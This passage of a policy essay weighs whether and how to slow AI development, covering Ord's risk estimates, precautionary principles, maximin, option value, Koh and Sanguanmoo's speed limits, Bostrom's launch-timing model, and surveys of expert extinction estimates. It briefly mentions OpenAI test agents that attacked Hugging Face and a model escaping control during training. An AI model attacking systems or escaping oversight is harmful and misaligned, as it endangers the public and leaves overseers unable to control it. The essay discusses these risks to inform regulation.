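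Ord's figure of 1 in 30 covers every man-made danger he had not foreseen, not only those from AI. It includes dangers from branches of chemistry or physics that do not exist yet. He lists unaligned AI separately, at 1 in 10, and no one can work out AI's share of the 1 in 30 from his other figures. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a review posted by MichaelA, points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. An AI danger nobody has described might therefore belong to the 1 in 10, to the 1 in 30, or partly to each.

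Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the unforeseen risks anywhere between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. MichaelA finds even this range surprisingly precise, and thinks that after years of research a careful person might still be unsure of the order of magnitude. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had estimated the risk from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 percent over a century, about a thirty-third of Ord's figure. It will be hard to settle with evidence which estimate is closer. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reassessed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war more likely, but it is hard to think of an event that would give him similar reason to raise his estimate for unidentified risks.

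Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 may also be too high. If unforeseen inventions had a 3 percent chance of ending humanity's prospects each century, they would probably cause lesser disasters more often, and no invention has yet killed a tenth of humanity by surprise. Ord could answer that the danger is new because the technology is new. If his estimate is right, governments have a strong reason to prepare for surprises in general, but a weaker reason to slow AI in particular, since nobody knows how much of the danger would come from AI.

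### Precautionary principles

A legislature that wanted to act on such dangers would probably appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. Their case relies on loss of control, which many experts have described and warned about. Extending the duty to dangers that nobody has described would be much harder, because a court would not have even incomplete evidence to consider.

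*Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) sets out critics' three main complaints about the principle: it is vague, government intervention creates risks of its own, and the principle often appeals to people only because fear stops them thinking about probabilities. Its defenders reply that people mishandle probabilities anyway and that the principle can correct for this.

The third complaint comes from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama. But he defends two narrower principles as exceptions. When a harm would be irreversible, he thinks regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their choices open, as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic, he thinks they should take special measures against it even if they cannot say how likely it is, as long as they consider what the measures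 cost and whether they might also cause a catastrophe. The first principle is easier to apply to unidentified risks, because people can value flexibility without knowing what they will need it for, but cannot take special measures against a catastrophe without some idea of what it is.

### Planning for the worst case

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is the strictest form of precaution. Suppose a new technology is worth +100 to the world if it turns out well and −1,000 if it turns out badly, and doing without it is worth 0. Someone who follows maximin compares −1,000 with 0 and rejects the technology, even if it is almost certain to turn out well.

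The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin made sense only when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care very little about gains beyond what the rule guarantees them, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. Sunstein, writing about regulation under Knightian uncertainty, observes that regulators rarely face a choice in which they would care so little about the gains. He says that if regulators eliminated the worst cases associated with AI, people would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

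Sunstein gives examples of how maximin can go wrong. Suppose that a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, and that nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes. Maximin requires a ban, although a country could easily absorb the loss. In another example, a society faces a long list of possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and can remove each one only at great expense. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a lesser disaster that has a 90 percent chance of happening. He also thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can often at least give a range for a probability, such as 1 to 5 percent.

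He does not reject the rule altogether. He thinks it makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cost a great deal. Regulators can often judge roughly whether these conditions hold without knowing any probabilities. He thinks no simple rule will do in the hardest cases. But if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protection against a genuine catastrophe reasonable, and AI is one of his examples.

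Farber proposes a compromise that takes the best case into account too. The decision-maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome).

With α = 1 this is maximin. For the technology worth +100 or −1,000, the score is 100 − 1,100α, so the decision-maker accepts it only if α is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. In this example α is used in the calculation just as a probability of disaster would be, but it represents how pessimistic the decision-maker has chosen to be. Farber likes the method because politicians and the public can understand the questions it raises: what are the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, and how hopeful should people be?

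Nobody can identify the worst outcome in a state of ignorance. Sunstein therefore distinguishes ignorance from Knightian uncertainty, and he defends maximin only for uncertainty, where regulators can at least list the outcomes. Assuming that the unknown worst outcome is always extinction does not extend his defence to ignorance. Every option would then have the same worst outcome, because humanity might also die out from something unforeseen if AI were delayed, and maximin would give no reason to prefer one option to another.

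### Unknown dangers on both sides

The tie is an example of a general objection to precaution. Delay might have unknown dangers, such as a pandemic that a better AI would have stopped, and it certainly deprives people of benefits that nobody has imagined yet. Phillips-Robins (2022) states the objection in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*. AI might design cures for humanity's worst diseases or it might destroy humanity, and a regulator cannot use the precautionary principle to determine whether building it or banning it is riskier. A regulator who took every possible harm seriously would have to rule out every option, including doing nothing.

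A common reply is to count only credible threats. Phillips-Robins answers that a regulator needs probabilities to decide which threats are credible, and might as well use them to weigh costs against benefits. The reply also wouldn't help with unidentified risks, because nobody can show that a threat is credible without saying what it is.

Phillips-Robins goes further and denies that policymakers are ever without probabilities. Someone who goes to a restaurant during an epidemic has in effect bet that it is safe enough, and a government that leaves AI alone has also made a bet. Sunstein objects to this kind of argument that an observer could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but it does not follow that the dogs have good grounds for them. He is right that an implied number may be worthless, but as Phillips-Robins argues, a government cannot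 avoid choosing, and a number written down can at least be corrected. Phillips-Robins does not trust the numbers completely, though, and says that when a calculation depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, regulators should also be able to make a convincing case in words.

The better answer to the objection is that delaying AI usually only postpones its unforeseen benefits, whereas an unforeseen extinction would be permanent. When physicists built the first laser in 1960, nobody foresaw that lasers would be used to play music from discs or reshape corneas. If they had built it five years later, people would probably have had most of those benefits about five years later. A government can also reverse a delay more easily than it can remove AI from every hospital and power station.

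This answer has limits. If delay postpones an AI-discovered cure by a year, the people who die of the disease in that year cannot be brought back, and a temporary restriction may become permanent through neglect. The difference in permanence justifies accepting some losses from delay, but not unlimited losses, and it gives no reason to delay if people would learn nothing from it.

### What waiting is worth

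Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more, and a small example shows what it depends on. Take the technology worth +100 or −1,000 again, but suppose now that the chance of the bad outcome is 5 percent. Releasing it immediately is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Waiting a year would cost a tenth of the benefit, so a good technology would be worth 90 instead of 100. If the year reveals every bad case, people release the technology only when it is good, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the year reveals nothing, they release it anyway, and waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5. In general, if the year reveals a share *r* of the bad cases, waiting is worth

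35.5 + 50*r*,

which equals 45 when *r* is 0.19. A delay that catches fewer than 19 percent of the bad cases is a waste, and one that catches more is worth having, although it misses most of them.

The answer depends heavily on the figures. If the chance of a bad outcome is 1 percent instead of 5, the expected loss falls from 50 to 10, and a year's delay has to reveal 99 percent of the bad cases to break even. If the year's research also leads people to reject one good technology in ten, the break-even share in the original example rises from 19 to about 36 percent. For a danger that nobody has identified, people would have to guess the probability, the size of the loss and the share of bad cases that a delay would reveal.

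The share may well be the weakest of these guesses. If a cautious government had kept CFCs off the market for ten years from 1930, chemists would have kept testing whether they were toxic or flammable, and CFCs would have passed. Hardly anyone would have thought to check for effects on the ozone layer, 20 kilometres up, and Lovelock could not have found CFCs in the Atlantic air if factories had not made them. The delay would have revealed almost nothing, because people learned of the harm only by using CFCs.

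### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people learn about a technology by doing, when they scale it up and see what happens, and by waiting, as its effects at the present scale become clearer. Learning by doing is dangerous because nobody can scale the technology back down, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The two can also depend on each other, since a side effect may appear only after people have used the technology widely for a long time, as with CFCs.

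A firm decides how far to scale the technology in each period. More of the technology is either always better or always worse. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows which, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also keener to expand than it should be. It might, for example, receive all of society's gains but bear only a fifth of its losses. The regulator doesn't know exactly how keen the firm is or what it will learn, so she looks for a rule that does best in the worst case.

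The regulator could tax the technology, limit its final scale or use some complicated mixture of the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a simpler rule they call an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and charges it nothing if it stays under the cap. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would expand the technology if she ran it herself with only her own information, and she adjusts it as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator of AI might let developers double the computing power they use for training each year, then allow a quadrupling after reassuring results or no increase after alarming ones.

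Their first theorem is that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the firm might learn and however much keener than society it might be to expand. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology herself, because the firm might turn out to know nothing that she doesn't. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. If the firm expands up to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it expands more slowly, it has a reason to hold back, such as bad news or the chance of bad news later. Since the firm is keener to expand than society, a reason good enough for the firm is good enough for society too.

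The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace. Other rules can match its guarantee, for example by adding payments that encourage the firm to expand as far as the cap, but at some point the regulator would do better by changing those payments. This matters in practice because a legislature cannot bind its successors, and a firm that expects the rules to change may rush or stall to influence the new ones.

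Earlier economists had studied one kind of learning at a time, and they reached different conclusions. As Koh and Sanguanmoo classify them, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) consider learning by waiting, and Joshua Gans (2025) considers learning by doing. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt a risky new technology gradually and speed up as it learns more. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans finds that if people discover harms only through use, society should generally adopt AI faster to find them sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. Both results are reasonable on their own assumptions, so a government has to ask which kind of learning would reveal the dangers it fears.

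A limited release combines the two. In the earlier example, suppose that people release the technology to a tenth of its eventual users for the first year, that this reveals half of the bad cases, and that a bad technology does a tenth of its damage in the process. The other nine-tenths of users wait, so a good technology is worth 91. The whole plan is worth

0.95 × 91 − 0.025 × 1,000 − 0.025 × 100 ≈ 59,

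compared with 45 for full release and 35.5 for a year of waiting that reveals nothing. But the calculation assumes that a tenth of the use does a tenth of the harm. That is reasonable for a coolant or a drug. It may be badly wrong for an AI system that could escape control, because a single copy might be enough. People can learn about an extinction by doing only if the technology produces smaller failures first.

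The theorems assume a regulator who lacks knowledge of the firm but knows a good deal about the danger. The model has one kind of bad state, and she knows how much harm it would do at each scale and starts with a probability for it. This makes the speed limit better suited to dangers that people can describe, such as loss of control, than to dangers that nobody has thought of. A regulator could label the bad state "something unforeseen", but she would have to invent the figures for its harm before she could work out the cap.

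The theorems also don't show that the cap should be low today. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They allowed in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, that AI may still be some distance from needing any policy action. They also show that their results still hold if time lets people fix a bad technology as well as recognize it. This brings in safety productivity and gives the regulator another reason to go slowly.

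A regulator who wanted the cap to respond to unidentified risks could track how often new kinds of incident appear. Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to calculate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. In a hypothetical case where developers had reported 200 incidents, 30 of them the only ones of their kind, the next incident would have about a 15 percent chance of being of a new kind. The regulator could tighten the cap when the estimated chance rose, provided that the law required developers to look for unlisted risks. But the estimate is reliable only if next year's models fail in much the same ways as this year's, and it doesn't measure how severe a new kind of failure would be.

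## The case against slowing AI

Regulation that slows AI also delays any benefits it would bring. Opponents of a slowdown think these could include cures for fatal diseases and protection against wars and pandemics, so they do not accept that delay is the cautious choice. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) uses the term "accelerationists" for those who want even highly capable models in use as quickly as possible. Other opponents would regulate AI quite strictly in hospitals or banks, but would not slow the technology itself.

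### The deaths that occur during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence might cure diseases and even restore old people to youthful health, and that anyone who wants to delay it should count the people who would die in the meantime. He has spent much of his career warning about existential risk and still thinks AI might kill everyone, but he thinks never building superintelligence is worse than it looks. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that everyone will also die if it is never built.

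He compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because a person who puts down the revolver is safe. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient will live for many more years. The patient might reasonably wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

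Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live for about 1,400 more years. Suppose that the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

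(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true until *x* reaches about 97 percent.

The threshold is high because the assumed gain is large. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent, and if it added just two years, the threshold would be below 5 percent. The comparison with never launching also has limited use, since most people who want to slow AI would welcome a safe superintelligence eventually.

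### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore also asks when to launch. In his basic timing model, people have a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety research lowers the risk of a fatal launch by the same proportion every year. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *r*, then after *t* years it is

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*),

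and the average person can expect to live for another

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁

years. The first term counts the years that people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

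(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

or at once if it is already lower. For example, if safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 19 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that takes eight months.

The table gives the launch level implied by this formula, and selected results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* showing the best delay for different starting risks.

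| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk is | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
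| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

In this model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, a short wait removes nearly all of it. If it falls by 0.1 percent a year, waiting barely reduces it, while one person in forty dies every year. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research is fairly slow but not useless.

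These figures give a year of life in the year 3000 the same value as next year. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, they have less reason to hurry, because the extra centuries lose most of their value while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, people who discount the future this way will not want to wait for it, and the best delay in both examples is zero.

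Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom allows for this in another version of his model, which keeps the discounting and the better quality of life but values each extra year a little less than the last. The delays get somewhat longer, but the risks people accept remain high. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

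The model gives opponents of pacing less support than the surgery comparison suggests. Amodei wants one or two extra years and believes they could greatly reduce the danger. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, the best delay in the table is 2.6 years, longer than he asks for. Under the model, launching at once is best for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent or thinks safety research achieves little. The calculation is a good argument against waiting for decades when the risk is moderate. Whether to wait two years depends on how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer, and people already disagreed about both before Bostrom's paper.

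### Moving fast and pausing late

Safety research probably does not progress at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will work on a superintelligent one. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

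In one of his scenarios, developers are five years from having such a system, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best plan is to pause at that point for about nine months if the risk is 20 percent today, or about 16 months if it is 50 percent. If people could also choose how soon to build the system, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately and then pause for 16 months, which would bring the launch 3.7 years earlier than with no intervention.

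Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AI development should slow down only in its final stage. Pacing would also slow the earlier stage. The two policies may be closer in practice than they sound, since Amodei also thinks that a slowdown made little sense while models were too weak to teach researchers much. They differ mainly over how close the final stage is. If AI systems already do enough research to speed up their own development, it may be close.

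Bostrom also thinks a pause could easily go wrong. If it came too early, people might conclude it had been pointless and refuse a later pause that they needed. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Officials might impose paperwork that slowed useful products without reducing the real dangers. An exemption for national security might move the most advanced work to the military, where outsiders could see less of it.

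He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might be hard to lift, and an international prohibition would be even harder because nobody could continue the work elsewhere. He suggests that a law allowing a system to launch once it met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that legislators would struggle to define those standards precisely.

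### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom says his calculation covers only people alive today, so extinction counts as about eight billion deaths, with nothing added for the generations who would never be born. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, though he thinks it may deserve some weight. When a reader took the 97 percent figure to mean an acceptable risk, he answered that this could be highly misleading. The figure is only the risk level at which launching superintelligence stops raising life expectancy.

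Another reader tested how much the result depends on ignoring future generations. He assumed people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, this would cut the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent, and people alive today could still expect to live for roughly 1,000 more years. So even a fairly small concern for future people is enough to justify a long delay instead of haste.

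The same reader pointed out that the model assigns the same value to a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and the certainty of killing 97 percent of people, if the survivors get their 1,400 years in either case. Almost anyone would be horrified by the second option, even though it leaves some people to rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would create great inequality between those who live and those who die. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out, so they are also reasons not to base policy on the model alone.

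In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also criticizes Bostrom's paper for measuring mostly people's well-being and largely ignoring what they want, including any wish that humanity should continue after them. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He objects, too, that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient agrees to his own operation and risks only his own life, whereas a developer who launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. Häggström would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This demanding condition raises a problem for his own side as well, since a government that delays AI does not ask the dying for their consent either.

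Häggström is angriest about Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the case for speed first and leaving the case that includes future generations for later. This objection is not evidence of a mistake in the calculation, and Bostrom repeats in his conclusion that he has left future generations for later work.

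Even people who care only about themselves would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Under the formula above, if safety research removed 10 percent of the risk each year, someone with five years to live would accept a launch at a risk of 65 percent, while someone with 60 years left would wait until the risk fell to 13 percent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward. The view that people gain little from living past about seventy would favour the young and a later date, but he rejects it because superintelligence might restore old people's health. This conflict is a serious problem for supporters of delay, who tend to talk as if everyone could wait equally long.

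Superintelligence may not be the only way to save these people, however. Bostrom grants that if researchers found an effective treatment for ageing without it, the best launch date could be decades later. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. A law that slowed only frontier AI would still let scientists use existing models, and perhaps specialized new ones, to look for drugs. A slowdown can fairly be blamed only for the deaths that faster progress at the frontier would have prevented, which must be far fewer than 170,000 a day, at least in the first years. New treatments have to pass clinical trials and reach patients, and Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly.

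### Other dangers that AI might reduce

Someone who cares about future generations may still want AI soon if it would protect those generations from other disasters. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could advise governments on the likely results of their decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. In a crisis, for example, two nuclear powers might use it to find an agreement that each could verify. It might also design a vaccine within hours of the first infections. Slowing AI would mean that people have to survive longer without this help.

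*How do AI timelines affect existential risk?* explains that delaying AI will tend to lower total existential risk if most of that risk comes from AI, but will tend to raise it if most comes from synthetic biology or other future technologies that a superintelligence could make safe.

Slowing AI would prolong exposure to other existential risks that superintelligence might remove, and Ord's estimates allow a rough comparison. He put the existential risk over a century at about 17 percent, with 10 percentage points from AI and about 7 from everything else. Spread evenly, the other risks come to about 0.07 points a year. Even if superintelligence would remove all of them at once, a two-year delay would add only about 0.14 points, so people would be safer overall if the delay cut the risk from AI from 10 percent to 9.8. A fifty-year ban would add about 3.5 points, which is much harder to justify.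 Ord's numbers are guesses, but the other risks would have to be many times larger than he thought to be a strong argument against a short delay.

AI would also be very valuable if it prevented a disaster that was not existential, such as a pandemic or nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people. But it may first make such disasters more likely. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, make swarms of armed drones possible, and raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. He therefore thinks any pause should be short once such systems exist. The same danger is also a reason not to hurry towards them, unless developers can get through the dangerous period quickly and safely.

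*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that evolutionary evidence undermines the belief that general intelligence is obviously valuable for survival, and that this weakens the claim that general AI would solve humanity's pressing problems. Humans used their intelligence to build nuclear weapons, but they also used it to eradicate smallpox. The evolutionary argument is a good reply to someone who takes the benefits of general AI for granted, but it doesn't show that a well-aligned AI would fail to deliver them.

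### Rules for uses, and compensation for harm

A third group of opponents, mostly lawyers and policy analysts, argue that the law should leave AI development alone and deal with the harm AI does. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments could not effectively restrict AI research in a world of competing states, and should instead support work on AI that would be friendly to people. Castro and McLaughlin defend an "innovation principle" in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They say that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk, so governments should generally encourage them and write targeted rules if specific problems occur. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects the common belief that fast-changing technology needs equally fast lawmaking, and warns that frightened legislators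 can also do harm.

The innovation principle is sensible for most technologies. Legislators in the 1990s could not have guessed which websites would cause trouble, and licensing all of them would have stopped many harmless businesses. But the fact that most innovations are safe does not mean that all of them are. Bostrom's urn of inventions is full of white balls, which are beneficial, but it may also contain a black one that would cause a catastrophe. A government can learn from its mistakes after a product injures some people, but it can prevent a catastrophe only by acting before one occurs.

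*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that regulators cannot list the effects of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in advance, because it keeps adapting and people use it in social systems that nobody fully understands. Rules based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell wants rules for specific uses, ways to remedy harm when it occurs, and perhaps insurance.

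Advocates of slowing AI start from the same ignorance of future harms and conclude that AI should advance slowly enough for people to notice them. Howell's approach is better when the harm is limited. If a hospital's AI system starts recommending the wrong dose of a drug, a medical regulator can order the hospital to stop using it, a court can make the hospital or the developer compensate the patients, and an insurer can charge more to hospitals that don't check their systems. None of this requires anyone to predict the fault or to delay AI in law firms or schools.

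Compensation becomes less workable as the harm grows. An insurer can pay a thousand injured patients, but not the victims of a disaster that bankrupts it, and after human extinction nobody would be left to compensate. Governments already recognize this problem with nuclear power. American law requires the owners of nuclear plants to carry insurance, but regulators also review a plant's design before they let anyone operate it.

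Rules about uses can also miss dangers that arise before anyone uses the product. OpenAI was still testing the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. A medical or financial regulator would have had no reason to look at them, because no hospital or bank had adopted them. If a model might escape control during training or testing, someone has to oversee the developer as well as the customer.

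Michael Frank, an analyst who favours light regulation in most areas, accepts part of this argument. In CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, he wants government agencies to apply existing law to AI in their own fields, since aviation safety law, for example, still applies when an algorithm is involved. He would let courts decide who is liable when an AI system hacks a computer. But he objects that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI mainly by use, will do little about existential risk. He wants Congress to start with that risk, partly because both parties take it seriously and partly because addressing the worst harms first helps prevent overregulation elsewhere. His proposals include safety officers at large AI companies and certificates for people who work on the most advanced systems. These would probably slow AI very little, but they show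 that one can support innovation and still want rules for developers.

### Rules that protect large companies

Frank also fears that regulation will protect the companies that already lead. Regulation often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, because both need lawyers, auditors and test reports. If these cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue would close. Large companies can also send experts to help write the rules, which may then suit them. Economists call this regulatory capture. Frank notes that many of the most important AI companies may not exist yet, and he does not want the law to prevent anyone from founding them.

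The American Enterprise Institute, which published Howell's report, has raised a related objection to a ban on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes its warning that one country stopping alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". An agency that can decide when each company may train its next model has a lot of power over which companies succeed, and companies will spend money to influence it.

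The fear of regulatory capture is reasonable when the heads of the leading companies are asking for a slowdown. But it is not evidence that they are wrong about the danger of AI, and a slowdown could hurt them more than it helps. If a law limits only the most expensive training runs, most start-ups will never reach the limit, and companies behind the frontier will have time to catch up. The law would protect the leaders if it also stopped newcomers from reaching the frontier, for example by requiring a costly licence to train any large model. Legislators can reduce this risk by exempting small developers, but they cannot safely exempt a small company whose model is as capable as the leaders'.

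Governments can also entrench large companies by doing nothing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* blames late regulation of social media for market power that is now very hard to undo. It is hard to know whether earlier rules would have kept that market open or given the first large companies another advantage. The answer probably depends on the rules. Requiring companies to let users take their data to a competitor makes it easier to start a rival company, while requiring them to hire fifty compliance officers makes it harder.

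## How likely the identified dangers are, and whether the estimates can guide law

In Bostrom's model, the best delay can range from zero to several decades, depending mainly on how dangerous superintelligence would be today and how quickly research could make it safer. Experts disagree widely about the danger. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most estimates lie between these, but they were made using different methods and often refer to different events.

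### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. They kept the description of the subject vague so that the survey wouldn't attract only people with strong opinions about it. About 15 percent replied, or 2,778 researchers.

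Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction. The first group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the second estimated the chance of this happening within a hundred years. The median answer in both groups was 5 percent. The third group considered only cases in which humans were unable to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10 percent.

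The last answer makes the group's estimates inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. No individual respondent was inconsistent, because each saw only one wording. Naming a particular danger may have made it easier to imagine.

Wording mattered even more when the researchers predicted dates. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how they were asked. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answers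 are not an accurate guide, but think AI researchers are still among the people best placed to guess.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave a median of about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and AI had also improved a great deal since 2023. AI researchers are not necessarily experts on the danger either, since many of those who answered the 2025 survey on why experts disagree knew little about the central ideas of AI safety.

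The researchers also chose the rate of progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. As a group, the researchers saw a real chance of extinction, but they were split almost evenly between slower and faster progress, although 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

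### Forecasts from other groups

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records at predicting world events, tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published on the website now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, though they distrust all such probabilities.

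The same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, has since set up a standing panel, whose members answered questions for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert thought it 62 percent likely that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters put this at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent. The panel also estimated the likelihood of a disaster that killed more than a tenth of humanity, with separate figures for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

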